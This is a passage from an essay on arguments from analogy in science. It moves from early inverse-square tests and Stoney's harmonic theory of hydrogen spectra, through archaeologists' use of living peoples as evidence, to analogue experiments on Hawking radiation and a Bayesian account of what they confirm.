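Physicists still test the inverse-square law of electric force with nested conductors. *Photon and Graviton Mass Limits*, a 2008 review, still treated the 1971 experiment by Williams, Faller and Hill as the landmark. If the photon, the particle of light, had a mass, electric force would fall off faster than the square of the distance, and their result limits that mass to about 2 × 10⁻⁵⁰ kg. *Testing non-classical theories of electromagnetism with ion interferometry* proposes a new kind of test that could detect a deviation in the exponent of a few times 10⁻²². It describes this as five orders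 of magnitude better than existing experiments, which implies that those had confirmed the exponent 2 to within a few times 10⁻¹⁷. In 2024, *Aspects of Non-local QED and the Weak Gravity Conjecture* still took its strictest limits of this type from an experiment with four concentric spheres, the largest about two metres across.

Laymon, another philosopher, notes a circularity in the early tests. Cavendish and Maxwell both used the inverse-square law to calculate how small a charge their instruments could detect. The circularity weakens their stated margins of error more than their finding of no charge, which did not depend on the calculation.

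### Atoms as tuning forks

A glowing gas gives off light at a few separate wavelengths, which appear in a spectroscope as bright lines, and a cool gas absorbs light at the same wavelengths. Similarly, a tuning fork sounds one pitch when struck and vibrates when another instrument sounds that pitch nearby. Many nineteenth-century physicists therefore treated atoms and molecules as tiny vibrating bodies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this analogy's role "programmatic", since for years it guided what researchers looked for.

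Some physicists looked for overtones in the light that elements emit. A violin string vibrates at a fundamental frequency and also at two, three, four and more times that frequency. If atoms vibrate like strings, the frequencies of an element's spectral lines should be whole-number multiples of some fundamental. Hartley's *On Homologous Spectra* reports that Stoney found such a pattern in hydrogen, identifying three of its four prominent visible lines as the 20th, 27th and 32nd harmonics of a single vibration.

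The match is remarkably good. Wavelength is inversely proportional to frequency, so multiplying each line's wavelength by its harmonic number should give the wavelength of the fundamental. Anders Ångström had measured the lines in units of a ten-millionth of a millimetre, now called ångströms:

| Line | Wavelength (ångströms) | Harmonic | Implied fundamental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 6562.10 | 20 | 131,242 |
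| Blue-green | 4860.74 | 27 | 131,240 |
| Violet | 4101.2 | 32 | 131,238 |

The three results agree to better than one part in 30,000, which is much too close to be an accident. But the agreement has nothing to do with overtones. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula that gives the wavelengths of all the visible hydrogen lines:

wavelength = 3645.6 × m²/(m² − 4), for m = 3, 4, 5, 6 and so on

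The frequencies are therefore proportional to (m² − 4)/m², or 1 − 4/m². Stoney's three lines correspond to m = 3, 4 and 6, and their frequencies are in the ratio

5/9 : 3/4 : 8/9 = 20/36 : 27/36 : 32/36 = 20 : 27 : 32

Stoney's series leaves out the line with m = 5. Its frequency is proportional to 21/25, which would make it harmonic number 30.24. Including it would require a fundamental 25 times lower, and the four lines would become harmonics 500, 675, 756 and 800. Adding the next line, with m = 7, raises the numbers to 24,500, 33,075, 37,044, 39,200 and 40,500. Any set of fractions has a common denominator, so any law that gives fractional frequencies will produce whole-number ratios. The ratio 20:27:32 was good evidence that hydrogen's lines obey some exact law, but poor evidence that the law was that of a vibrating string.

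A string's overtones are evenly spaced and rise without limit. Hydrogen's lines also differ in this respect, because they get closer together towards a wavelength of 3645.6 ångströms, and the formula allows none in this series at shorter wavelengths. Ångström's four lines already get closer together, but they are too few to show that there is a limit.

In elements with more lines, coincidental matches were the greater danger. A spectrum of 500 lines contains almost 125,000 pairs, and some of them will come close to a ratio of small whole numbers by chance. A list of harmonic ratios found in such a spectrum therefore means little without an estimate of how many to expect by chance. By the early 1880s the search for harmonic ratios had failed. In 1881 the physicist Arthur Schuster concluded, "Most probably some law hitherto undiscovered exists" (quoted in ChemTeam's *The Balmer Formula*).

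Balmer was still thinking about music when he found that law. According to *Tuning the Atoms*, he explained his formula in terms of overtones and a fundamental tone. He had worked it out from Ångström's four lines, and it predicted a fifth line, at 3969.65 ångströms, that he had never heard of. A colleague, Eduard Hagenbach, told him that astronomers and spectroscopists had already measured this line and several more in the ultraviolet, and the formula fitted them all closely. A mistaken picture of the atom had helped to produce an accurate formula, but the formula's success came from the measurements and did not support the picture.

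Niels Bohr explained the formula in 1913. In his model the electron in a hydrogen atom can have only certain energies, proportional to −1/n² for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the atom emits a photon when the electron drops from a higher level to a lower one. The frequency of the light is proportional to the difference between the two energies. For a drop from level m to level 2, this is

1/4 − 1/m² = (m² − 4)/4m²

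which is Balmer's formula apart from a constant. Each line thus belongs to a pair of energy levels, and no single vibration underlies them all. The model also explained a rule that Walther Ritz had introduced in 1908, which *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* describes: adding or subtracting the frequencies of certain known lines gives the frequencies of others. Subtracting the frequency of the red line (a drop from level 3 to 2) from that of the blue-green one (from 4 to 2) gives the frequency for a drop from 4 to 3. The wavelength comes to about 18,750 ångströms, in the infrared, where hydrogen does have a line. Quantum mechanics later replaced Bohr's orbits but kept the energy levels.

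Priestley and Stoney both inferred the cause of an effect in the target from the cause of a similar effect in the source, but Priestley's effect was stronger evidence for the cause he inferred. If force falls off as a power of distance, only an exponent of 2 leaves no force inside a hollow sphere, so the observation distinguished Priestley's hypothesis from its nearest rivals. Whole-number ratios are just as probable under Balmer's law as under Stoney's, so they favour neither. Nobody had yet thought of Balmer's law in 1871, but Stoney could still have asked why an atom would emit its 20th, 27th and 32nd harmonics and none of the first nineteen.

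### Analogies that rest on mathematics alone

Priestley and Stoney each made a physical comparison as well as a mathematical one. Priestley compared two forces, and Stoney compared two vibrating things. Physicists have sometimes relied on mathematical similarities alone. The philosopher Mark Steiner calls an analogy "Pythagorean" if it rests on mathematical similarities with no known physical basis at the time. His examples come from early twentieth-century physics and include Erwin Schrödinger's guess at the form of a wave equation consistent with relativity. According to Steiner, Schrödinger made substitutions that had a mathematical precedent but no physical justification.

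Steiner thinks that the success of such guesses should puzzle us, because if two systems have nothing physical in common, it is hard to see why a formula that fits one should be a guide to the other. The philosopher Michael Liston replied that physicists may rely on such analogies simply because they have worked before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody has said what makes a new analogy similar to the ones that worked. Liston's argument would also need a count of the analogies that failed, few of which are published.

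Bartha denies that mathematical similarity is enough. Under his *requirement of physical analogy*, an argument from analogy in the empirical sciences is plausible only if some of the relevant similarities have known physical significance. If an argument chains several analogies together, only one of them needs a physical basis. He answers Steiner by arguing that when the historical examples are divided into steps, at least one step has such a basis.

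The requirement follows from his articulation model, which demands potential for generalisation. In science, he takes this to mean that one theory might someday cover both source and target. Priestley's argument meets the requirement because his contemporaries commonly thought of both gravity and electricity as forces that act at a distance, and the two cases matched exactly, with no force inside either shell. A single theory of both was a reasonable hope in 1767, although physicists later unified electricity with magnetism instead.

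Fraser's counterexample comes from the early 1970s, when the physicists Kenneth Wilson and John Kogut borrowed a method from the study of magnets for use in particle physics. In *The development of renormalization group methods for particle physics*, Fraser (2018) worked out which parts of the two theories Wilson and Kogut matched. Below a critical temperature, an iron bar can become magnetic without any outside magnet. The Ising model represents the iron as a grid of atoms, each with a "spin" that can take different values. As the iron approaches the critical temperature, the atoms' spins become correlated over distances that grow without limit. Ordinary calculations then break down, because they involve infinitely many variables and give infinite answers. Wilson had dealt with this problem using the *renormalisation group*, which repeatedly rescales the description of the system from short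 distances to long ones.

Particle physicists had a similar difficulty. They describe particles by means of quantum fields, and their calculations also gave infinite answers. Existing methods for removing the infinities worked only for some kinds of interaction and had little justification beyond their success. Wilson and Kogut began with a simple quantum field defined only at the points of a grid, and matched it with the magnet:

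| Magnet (source) | Quantum field (target) |
|---|---|
| Grid of atoms in space | Grid of points in space, with time added |
| Spin of each atom | Value of the field at each point |
| Correlation between the spins of two atoms | Propagator, roughly the probability that a particle travels from one point to another |
| Correlations spread over unlimited distances | Grid spacing shrinks to zero |
| Rescaling from short distances to long ones | Rescaling from high energies to low ones |
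| **The procedure gives finite answers** | **The procedure gives finite answers (inferred)** |

The correlations and the propagators become equal, apart from a scale factor, when one replaces the time t by the imaginary quantity −it. This substitution is one reason Fraser considers the analogy purely formal. It turns one spatial direction in the iron into time in the quantum theory, so causes and effects in the magnet do not correspond to causes and effects among the particles. Yet the method worked for the simple field, and physicists then applied it to other interactions.

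Fraser holds that the argument does not depend on physical similarities between the two systems, though both are fields in a broad sense and look much the same at different scales. Researchers have since applied renormalisation methods in economics. Markets, magnets and particles share a type of mathematical problem, but they are unlikely to have any physical property in common that could explain why the methods suit all three.

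The counterexample is convincing but limited. Wilson and Kogut wanted a procedure for building models, and whether that procedure yields finite answers is a mathematical question. The analogy gave them a reason to try the procedure, but no reason to think that any particular particle behaves as the resulting model predicts. Fraser accepts this and holds that purely formal analogies cannot support conclusions about physical facts in the target. So the example shows that Bartha's requirement is too strict for arguments about methods, but does not refute it for arguments about physical facts, like Priestley's. Schrödinger's equation describes how particles behave, so Fraser's defence does not extend to it. Unless Bartha is right that one of Schrödinger's steps had a physical basis, the equation's success is as puzzling as Steiner says.

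## Living peoples as evidence about ancient ones

Archaeologists cannot ask an ancient potter what a mark on a pot meant, so they often look at what living people do with similar things. They call this method *ethnographic analogy*, after ethnography, the description of peoples by observers who visit them or live among them. The source is a people whose behaviour someone has recorded, and the target is an ancient people who left objects but no account of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that analogy may be the only way to reach a conclusion in such cases, as it may be for parts of the universe that nobody can observe. Archaeologists disagree about whether it is the only way in their field.

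### Owners' marks on Moche pots

The Moche people lived on the north coast of Peru from about AD 100 to 800. Roughly a tenth of their plain cooking pots have small, careless marks on the neck, made with a blunt tool or a fingertip. In 1971 the archaeologist Christopher Donnan reported that potters in central Peru put very similar marks on their pots. In Tarica, a pottery-making village, families that share a kiln or a storage shed mark their pots so they can sort them afterwards. Potters who travel together to remote places do the same when they fire their work in one batch to save fuel. Donnan inferred that Moche potters had also shared facilities and marked their pots to tell them apart.

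Observers of the living potters know that those who fire their pots together mark them so they can sort them afterward. The same practice would explain why Moche marks are rare and plain. Potters who fired their work alone would not have needed marks, and a mark that only had to last until the pots were sorted could be simple.

Donnan also showed fragments of Moche pots to modern potters, who at once identified the marks as the kind they use. Because the potters were reading the marks by their own custom, their answer confirms that the marks look alike but is not separate evidence of what the Moche meant by them. A mark could instead have identified a customer. Archaeologists could test this, because pots that carry the same mark should show the same shaping habits if the mark stood for a potter, but not if it stood for a customer.

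Donnan's analogy does not show whether the Moche potters stayed at home, like those of Tarica, or travelled. In *Producción alfarera itinerante en los Andes* (2020), Ramón Joffré argues that Andean archaeologists have hardly considered the second possibility. Travelling potters are common in the Andes today. They usually leave home after the main harvest, when dry weather speeds their work and customers have crops to trade, and they commonly exchange a pot for the amount of grain it holds. Yet archaeologists tend to assume that local potters made the household pots they dig up, and they ask for evidence only when someone suggests travelling ones. Nobody has found a trace that would identify travelling potters in the precolonial Andes or rule them out. The assumption that potters stayed at home therefore also rests on analogy, but archaeologists seldom state its source.

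### San testimony and southern African rock art

The meaning of a painting is much harder to infer than the way people sorted pots, a practical task that any group of potters might face. Ancient people painted animals, human figures and patterns on rock in many parts of southern Africa. The San, indigenous peoples of the region, do not paint on rock today, but they have shamans, ritual specialists who enter trances. Since the 1970s researchers, notably David Lewis-Williams, have interpreted the paintings through San stories and dances, including nineteenth-century accounts from the /Xam, a San people. In San ritual the eland, a large antelope, represents the power of a shaman in trance. Lewis-Williams interprets painted eland in the same way, and certain postures and patterns as signs of trance.

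In *Ethnographic Analogy, the Comparative Method, and Archaeological Special Pleading*, the philosopher Currie gives two reasons for this reading. The San live where the painters lived and may have inherited their culture, although about 3,000 years separate the painters from the earliest reports. The reading also explains details of the paintings that otherwise make little sense. Archaeologists call such an analogy *direct* because a line of cultural descent may connect the source with the target.

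The analogy's weakness is in its source, the recent San, who no longer paint. A modern observer can learn what an eland means in a San story or dance but cannot watch a San painter paint one. Going from stories and dances to paintings therefore requires an inference, and going from the recent San to the ancient painters requires another.

### The same reading in European caves

Lewis-Williams and his colleague Thomas Dowson applied the trance interpretation to the cave art of Ice Age Europe, where simple patterns had long puzzled archaeologists. People in altered states of consciousness tend to see certain regular patterns, called *entoptic* because they arise within the visual system. They proposed that shamans saw such patterns in trance and drew them on the rock. No known line of descent connects the San with the European painters, so this is an *indirect* analogy, which relies on what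 all human brains have in common.

| | Southern African paintings | European cave art |
|---|---|---|
| What connects the San with the painters | A shared region and perhaps a shared culture | A shared human nervous system |
| Time between them | About 3,000 years | More than 10,000 years |
| What must have stayed the same | The meanings of particular images | The effects of trance on vision |
| What the analogy could show | That an eland stands for a shaman's power | That a pattern records a vision |

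A shared nervous system is a more stable link between living and ancient peoples than a tradition, but it supports a much narrower conclusion. People learn what an eland stands for from other people, so a shared brain gives no reason to expect that an animal on a French cave wall had a similar meaning. Patterns such as dots and grids are also weak evidence for the trance interpretation. They support it only if painters who had experienced trance were more likely to draw them than painters who had not. Research on trance can establish what people see in that state, but not how often other people draw dots and grids for decoration or for counting.

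The European argument also depends on the southern African one. Its model of shamans who paint what they see comes largely from the San, and the claim that San shamans did this is itself an inference. Any doubt about the southern African reading therefore adds to the separate doubts about the European one.

### Descent and similar circumstances

Currie compares the two kinds of analogy with two methods in biology. His example is a group of human relatives whose bones researchers found on the Indonesian island of Flores. Adults were about a metre tall and had small brains. They may have inherited both features from a small early ancestor, or their ancestors may have been larger and evolved to be smaller on the island, as elephants there did.

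Some biologists objected to the idea that the Flores people were dwarfs. A mammal's brain finishes growing before its body does, so an animal that becomes a dwarf by growing for a shorter time should have a large brain for its size. This model predicted a Flores brain twice as big as the actual one. Eleanor Weston and Adrian Lister checked the model against extinct dwarf hippopotamuses and found that their brains had shrunk more than it predicted. This answered the objection, though it did not show that the Flores people were dwarfs.

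Currie argues that an inference along a line of descent depends on how similar the two cases are in the relevant respects, how easily the trait changes, and how much time has passed. An inference from similar circumstances depends on how closely related the cases are, how similar they are in the relevant respects, and how many independent cases show the same features together. Like Norton, he does not think any general rule can settle whether an analogy is good.

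Currie suspects that direct analogies are often of little use in archaeology, because human behaviour changes easily. He accepts that song, story and ritual may preserve some things well, and gives an example of how to check whether they have. Hopi people in the American Southwest identified objects from a grave about a thousand years old and correctly predicted what else it contained. This suggests a durable tradition, although they may have known other graves of the same kind.

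He is more hopeful about indirect analogies. People are adaptable, so those who face the same problem should often arrive at the same solution, and even an imperfect match can count as evidence. Ascher (1961), in *Analogy in Archaeological Interpretation*, had already advised archaeologists to look for peoples who use similar environments in similar ways. This reasoning suits the Moche marks, since any potters who share a kiln need some way to sort their pots. It is much weaker for the European caves, because nobody knows what problem, if any, the patterns solved.

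### Critics of the trance reading

Some critics doubt the San testimony itself. Much of it comes from the nineteenth century, and Berrocal, an archaeologist, warns that an ethnographer may record one person's explanation as if it were everybody's. Members of a group often know different things, and one image can have several meanings. Another archaeologist, Grant McCall, questions whether "shamanism" is a single kind of practice. If the religions of hunting peoples vary widely, similar images need not indicate similar rituals. Other critics point out that a painting of an animal may simply depict an animal the painter liked, such as an eland.

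Currie replies that none of these objections defeats ethnographic analogy in general. Hippopotamuses and humans differ enormously, yet the hippopotamuses were good evidence about dwarfism because they were similar to humans in the way that mattered. Likewise, "shaman" can be a loose category and still support an inference, provided that the particular features involved reliably occur together. He treats the difficulty of reading symbols as an ordinary shortage of evidence, which biologists also face. But he takes no side on whether the trance reading is correct, and its supporters still have to show that trance and painting occur together.

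Work by the archaeologist Christine VanPool in 2009 suggests how archaeologists might use living peoples as evidence about ancient ones. She separates the effects of trance that all people share from the meanings of the visions, which vary between cultures. Large doses of nicotine limit the colours people see to white, yellow and black, while the cactus peyote produces vivid colours, and the art associated with each drug reflects the difference. She therefore looks for several traces of shamanism at one site, such as plant remains, pipes, musical instruments and images in the expected colours.

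Several weak signs can together make a strong case. Suppose three signs are each three times as likely at a site where shamans worked as at one where they did not. If the signs are independent, all three together are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as likely. But tobacco and pipes are not independent, because they occur together wherever people smoke. Finding both adds little to finding one, so the total would be closer to 3 × 3 = 9. White, yellow and black images are more informative because ordinary smoking would not explain them.

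### Whether analogy can count as evidence

Archaeologists distrust analogy partly because of how it was once used. In lectures first given in 1906, the geologist William Sollas matched the peoples of Ice Age Europe with living ones: the Aurignacians with the San and the Magdalenians with the Inuit. Unlike Lewis-Williams, who later argued from a shared psychology, Sollas believed that stronger races had driven the descendants of the ancient Europeans to the edges of the earth, where they still lived in much the same way. Wylie (1985), in *The Reaction against Analogy*, objects that Sollas assumed the similarity he needed to establish. His theory that living peoples represented stages of the past determined the answer before he examined any site.

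By 1980 the archaeologist Richard Gould had concluded that analogy was "an idea whose time is gone". He thought it made the past look like the present and so hid any ancient way of life with no living counterpart. He wanted to replace it with general principles about how environments constrain behaviour.

Wylie answers that the proposed replacements for analogy also rely on it, because a principle drawn from living peoples applies to ancient ones only if the two are alike in the relevant way. Even recognising an object as a tool can depend on analogy. In 1699 the antiquary Edward Lhwyd found Scottish Highlanders who believed the chipped stones in their fields were arrowheads that elves had shot from the sky. He recognised them as human work because Native Americans in New England were still making arrowheads just like them.

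Lewis Binford took a position between these two in *Smudge Pits and Hide Smoking* (1967). He accepted analogy as a source of questions but held that only further tests could support an answer. His example was a group of fifteen small pits around the edge of an ancient farmstead in southern Illinois. Each was about 30 centimetres across and 34 deep, and held charred corncobs without kernels. The cobs had burned with too little air, which would have produced a lot of smoke. Excavators elsewhere had interpreted similar pits as storage pits, post holes or the remains of a ceremony, and Binford had once suggested that the smoke kept mosquitoes away.

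Binford found written accounts of Native Americans smoking animal hides over small pits. A French writer described the Natchez doing so in 1753, with maize ears among the fuel, and the Creek used corncobs. Peoples on the Great Plains and around the Great Lakes mostly burned other things, such as rotten wood, and archaeologists had found no corncob pits there. Binford therefore proposed that the corncob pits in Illinois were for smoking hides.

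Lewis Binford derived several predictions from accounts of Native Americans smoking hides over small pits. Families smoked hides at their main camps in spring and summer, so the pits should occur almost only at camps occupied in those seasons. If people made clothes in the same place, needles should turn up near the pits. Women smoked the hides, so the style of the pits should vary with the style of other things women made, such as pottery. Binford also advised archaeologists to look for other activities that would leave the same kind of pit.

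Two years later, another archaeologist argued that people in some areas had used such pits to blacken the insides of pots with smoke. Binford's prediction about style cannot distinguish the two uses, because women who smoked pots would also leave pits that varied with their pottery. Season and needles are better tests. Until archaeologists apply them, the safe conclusion is only that people used the pits to make smoke.

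Currie thinks Binford was too strict in denying that analogy can itself be evidence. The close match in shape, fuel and region raised the probability that the pits were used for smoking hides, even though it didn't rule out a rival explanation. A conference paper, *Three Uses of Analogy*, distinguishes between supporting an interpretation, suggesting one, and giving a reason to test one. Currie and Binford disagree about the first. Binford's analogy did at least the other two, since the written accounts gave him a reason to test hide smoking before other ideas.

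Wylie wants researchers to improve analogies by studying what links the features in living cases and then looking for independent traces in the ground. Ravn's *Ethnographic analogy from the Pacific* similarly asks archaeologists to weigh differences as well as similarities, and to revise an analogy when excavated evidence conflicts with it.

The debate over whether people hunted mammoths in North America shows why the links matter. Spear points lie among some mammoth skeletons, which suggests hunting. But the mammoths' leg bones are mostly whole, while modern hunters in the Congo's Ituri Forest break open elephants' leg bones for the fatty marrow. The archaeologist Gary Haynes found that whether hunters bother with marrow depends on how hard food is to get. People who shot whole herds of elephants to reduce their numbers left the leg bones intact because they had other food, and wolves leave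 much of a carcass uneaten when prey is weak and plentiful. Mammoths weakened by drought or a late freeze could have been just as easy to kill, so their whole leg bones don't rule out hunting.

Whole bones could therefore have been left by hunters or by scavengers who had plenty to eat. To tell which, archaeologists would need a trace that scavengers do not leave, such as a spear point lodged in a bone that had begun to heal.

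## Sound waves as evidence about black holes

Physicists studying whether black holes give off radiation have even less evidence to work with than archaeologists do. Stephen Hawking predicted the radiation in 1974, and nobody has detected it. Several groups have instead built laboratory systems in which sound, or some other wave, obeys the same equation as light near a black hole. Philosophers call these *analogue experiments*. Unlike Priestley and Donnan, who used existing source cases, these experimenters build the source to match the target.

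### Why nobody has seen Hawking radiation

A black hole is a region whose gravity is so strong that not even light can leave it. Its boundary is the *event horizon*. If general relativity were the whole story, a black hole would absorb everything and emit nothing, so its temperature would be zero. Hawking used general relativity for the hole itself but quantum theory for the light and matter around it, a combination that physicists call *quantum field theory in curved spacetime*. He found that a field which is empty before a star collapses does not look empty to a distant observer afterwards. The observer sees particles streaming away from the hole, each with a partner that falls in. The particles have the mix of frequencies that a hot body would emit, which is what physicists mean by *thermal* radiation, and the temperature is

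T = ħc³ / (8πGMk)

Here M is the hole's mass, c the speed of light, G the constant of gravitation, ħ Planck's constant divided by 2π, and k Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. For a black hole with the mass of the sun,

T = (1.055 × 10⁻³⁴ × 2.69 × 10²⁵) / (8π × 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 1.99 × 10³⁰ × 1.38 × 10⁻²³) ≈ 6.2 × 10⁻⁸ K

The cosmic microwave background, a faint glow left over from the early universe, fills space at about 2.7 K. This is about 44 million times warmer than the hole, so the hole takes in far more heat than it gives out. Thébault (2016), in *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?*, compares the search for Hawking radiation to looking for the heat of an ice cube against an exploding nuclear bomb. Heavier holes are even colder. A black hole as warm as the background would have a mass of about 4.5 × 10²² kg, roughly three-fifths that of the moon, and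 astronomers know of no black hole nearly that light.

Hawking's calculation also has a weak point, the *trans-Planckian problem*. Waves stretch as they climb away from the horizon, so the waves that reach a distant observer must have started out much shorter. Far enough back, they would have been shorter than the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m, a scale at which physicists expect the equations Hawking used to fail. Other derivations give the same temperature, but according to Bernal, Cortés-Ortiz and Bermudez (2026), in *Analogue Hawking radiation in nonlinear quantum optics*, they all rely on the same extrapolation to tiny lengths.

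### Unruh's waterfall

In 1972 the physicist William Unruh imagined a fish screaming as it goes over a waterfall, as *Hawking for everyone* (Pinochet, 2024) recounts. The water speeds up as it falls, and the point where it starts to move faster than sound travels through it is a horizon for sound. Once the fish passes that point, other fish upstream can no longer hear its screams.

In 1981 Unruh showed that the comparison is mathematically exact for small ripples of sound in a smoothly flowing fluid. Their wave equation has the same form as the equation for a field in curved spacetime. In the fluid, the term that matters most is

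c² − v²

where c is the speed of sound and v the speed of the flow. For a black hole, in suitable coordinates, the matching term is

c² − 2GM/r

where c is now the speed of light and r the distance from the centre. The two agree if v = √(2GM/r). A black hole therefore affects light as if space were a fluid falling inwards at that speed. The speed reaches c at r = 2GM/c², which is the radius of the event horizon, about three kilometres for the mass of the sun.

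The temperature of a sonic horizon depends on how sharply the flow overtakes the sound there:

T = (ħ / 2πk) × (the rate at which v − c increases across the horizon)

The same rule gives the temperature of a black hole. The speed of light is constant, and v = √(2GM/r) changes with r at the rate v/2r. At the horizon this rate is c³/4GM, and putting it into the rule gives Hawking's formula.

A fluid also has its own version of the trans-Planckian problem. The equations of fluid flow treat the fluid as continuous, and they fail at distances as short as the spacing between atoms. The difference is that physicists know what happens in a fluid at those distances:

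| Fluid (source) | Black hole (target) |
|---|---|
| Sound | Light and other fields |
| Flow overtakes sound at the sonic horizon | Light cannot escape from the event horizon |
| Known equations fail near the spacing between atoms | Known equations probably fail near the Planck length |
| Physicists know what replaces them | Nobody knows what replaces them |
| **The horizon emits thermal sound** | **The horizon emits thermal radiation (inferred)** |

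Unruh later ran numerical calculations in which the fluid equations broke down at short distances, and the horizon still emitted thermal sound. An experiment could show whether a real fluid behaves the same way.

### Experiments with water and cold atoms

Some of the early experiments used water. *Measurement of stimulated Hawking emission in an analogue system* (2010) reports an experiment on surface waves in an open channel of varying depth. Water is turbulent and viscous, so an effect that appears even there is probably not limited to one idealized system. But the experimenters had to send waves in and watch how the horizon converted them, whereas a real black hole would radiate spontaneously. Their flow also imitated a *white hole*, which is a black hole run backwards in time.

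Jeff Steinhauer's group at the Technion in Haifa looked for spontaneous radiation in a *Bose–Einstein condensate*, a gas so cold that its atoms behave as a single quantum object. In *Observation of quantum Hawking radiation and its entanglement* (2015, published in a journal in 2016), Steinhauer held rubidium atoms in a line with one laser beam and used a second to create a sharp step in energy, which he swept along the line. Relative to the step, the atoms flowed towards it and sped up as they dropped over it, like water over a fall. Before the step, the atoms moved at 0.24 mm per second and sound at 0.57. Beyond it, the atoms moved at 1.02 mm per second and sound at only 0.25, so no sound could get back across the step.

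Steinhauer detected the escaping sound indirectly, by looking for pairs of ripples. A ripple that escapes against the flow moves away from the step at 0.57 − 0.24 = 0.33 mm per second, while the current carries its partner the other way at 1.02 − 0.25 = 0.77 mm per second. After a hundredth of a second, the two should be 3.3 and 7.7 thousandths of a millimetre from the step, on opposite sides. Steinhauer compared the density of atoms at every pair of points in 4,600 runs over six days. Densities on opposite sides of the step were correlated at roughly the pairs of points this reasoning predicts. He found that the distribution of energies was approximately thermal. The high-energy pairs were also *entangled*, meaning they were more closely correlated than classical waves could be, although this result assumes that sounds of different frequencies are uncorrelated.

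*Observation of thermal Hawking radiation at the Hawking temperature* (Muñoz de Nova, Golubkov and colleagues, 2018; published in a journal in 2019) describes a later test of the temperature by Steinhauer's group, using 8,000 atoms and 7,400 runs. The temperature rule assumes that waves of every length travel at the same speed, as light does in empty space. In a condensate only long sound waves do, so the group kept the horizon cool enough for long waves to dominate. From the measured flow they predicted a temperature of 0.35 billionths of a kelvin. They then calculated the spectrum that this temperature should produce, and it closely matched the measured spectrum with no adjustable quantity. The experiment therefore showed that the spectrum fits the predicted temperature, but it did not measure the temperature separately.

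The laboratory horizon was about 180 times colder than a black hole of one solar mass would be, but the group could still detect its radiation because they could observe both sides of the horizon. Stray heat adds sound to one side or the other, but few things other than Hawking radiation would create matching sounds on both. Nobody can use this method on a real black hole, because half of each pair of Hawking particles is inside, where it can't be observed.

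The analogy between fluids and black holes has another limit, which better equipment would not remove. The shared equation describes how waves move through a given flow or spacetime, but not how the waves change that flow or spacetime. According to Hawking, a black hole loses mass as it radiates and so grows hotter. A condensate responds to energy loss according to its own laws. *Hydrodynamic simulations of rotating black holes* (2021) therefore urges caution about connecting the thermal spectrum in the condensate with the thermodynamics of black holes.

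In 2019 philosophers on both sides of the debate wrote that nobody had yet reproduced the condensate results. *Resonant analogue configurations in atomic condensates*, a November 2026 review by Muñoz de Nova, Fernández Palacios and colleagues, calls the 2016 result the "first claimed detection" and counts later measurements of the temperature and steadiness of the emission as confirmation. Its first author was also the first author of the 2018 paper, so the review is not independent. Researchers now also use optical fibres and fluids made of light, and have seen laboratory versions of several other effects that theorists predict for black holes or the early universe. They have not yet convincingly produced a *black-hole laser*, in which radiation bounces between two horizons and grows.

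The experiments are thus good evidence that horizons in condensates radiate. It is less clear what they show about black holes, and *The Infra-Red Road to Quantum Gravity* (2025) describes physicists as still divided over the value of analogies between very different systems. Steinhauer has spoken of an experimental confirmation of Hawking's prediction, but another physicist, Daniel Harlow, called the work an amusing feat of engineering that "won't teach us anything about black holes".

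### The argument from a shared assumption

The philosophers Radin Dardashti, Karim Thébault and Eric Winsberg defended a version of Steinhauer's view in 2017, and Stephan Hartmann later joined them in formulating it in terms of probability. They start from the fact that ordinary experiments also need an argument for applying their results outside the laboratory. Researchers who want to know how well the iron in the earth's core conducts heat squeeze and heat small samples in a press. They can learn about the core this way only if iron there behaves like iron in the press.

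For black holes, the argument relies on an assumption about both systems, which Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2019), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, call X:

X: physics at very short distances does not significantly disturb the Hawking effect.

If the radiation barely depends on physics at short distances, that removes the main reason for doubting Hawking's calculation, both for black holes and for the fluid. Unruh and Ralf Schützhold gave theoretical support for this in 2005 by showing that many possible changes to short-distance physics leave the radiation almost unaffected. Their proof needs several conditions, however, and nobody knows whether black holes meet them.

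An example with invented numbers shows how the inference works. Let L be the claim that the laboratory horizon radiates and B the claim that black holes do. Suppose that X is as likely as not, that each effect has probability 0.9 if X is true and 0.5 if it is false, and that the two effects are connected only through X. Before the experiment,

P(B) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

and P(L) is the same. Seeing the laboratory effect makes X more probable:

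P(X | L) = (0.5 × 0.9) / 0.70 ≈ 0.64

The new probability of X then changes the probability that black holes radiate:

P(B | L) ≈ 0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.5 ≈ 0.76

The experiment confirms the black-hole hypothesis in the usual sense of raising its probability. Dardashti and colleagues prove that the experiment always does this if X is neither certain nor ruled out, X makes both effects more probable, and the observation supports the theory of the laboratory system.

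Suppose instead that the two systems share no assumption. The laboratory effect depends on a claim about atoms and the black-hole effect on a separate claim about spacetime. Each claim has probability 0.5, and the two are independent. Seeing the laboratory effect raises the probability of the claim about atoms to 0.64 as before, but the claim about spacetime stays at 0.5, so P(B) stays at 0.70. The equations for the two systems still match perfectly, but the laboratory result gives no evidence about the black hole. Dardashti and colleagues accept this, so their position is compatible with Fraser's view that a purely formal analogy cannot support a conclusion about physical facts in the target.

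Experiments in further media add less and less. With the same numbers, and assuming that each medium gives an independent test of X:

| Media in which the effect appears | Probability that black holes radiate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.90 |

The figure can never exceed 0.9, the probability of the effect if X is certain. Dardashti and colleagues call this *saturation*, and they conclude that even a very wide range of experiments would not settle whether black holes radiate. Thébault had earlier hoped that experiments in many media might provide conclusive support.

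The example also depends heavily on the probability of 0.5 assigned to the laboratory effect if X is false. Physicists know a great deal about condensates, and theorists had predicted the group's results before the experiment. If they were confident enough to give the laboratory effect a probability of 0.85 even with X false, then seeing it raises P(X) only to 0.51 and P(B) only to 0.71. Dardashti and colleagues conclude that a less familiar medium, such as superfluid helium-3, would provide more information about black holes than a condensate would. They think the trans-Planckian problem leaves enough doubt about every medium for the experiments to matter. That is easier to accept for water than for condensates, whose theory is so well tested.

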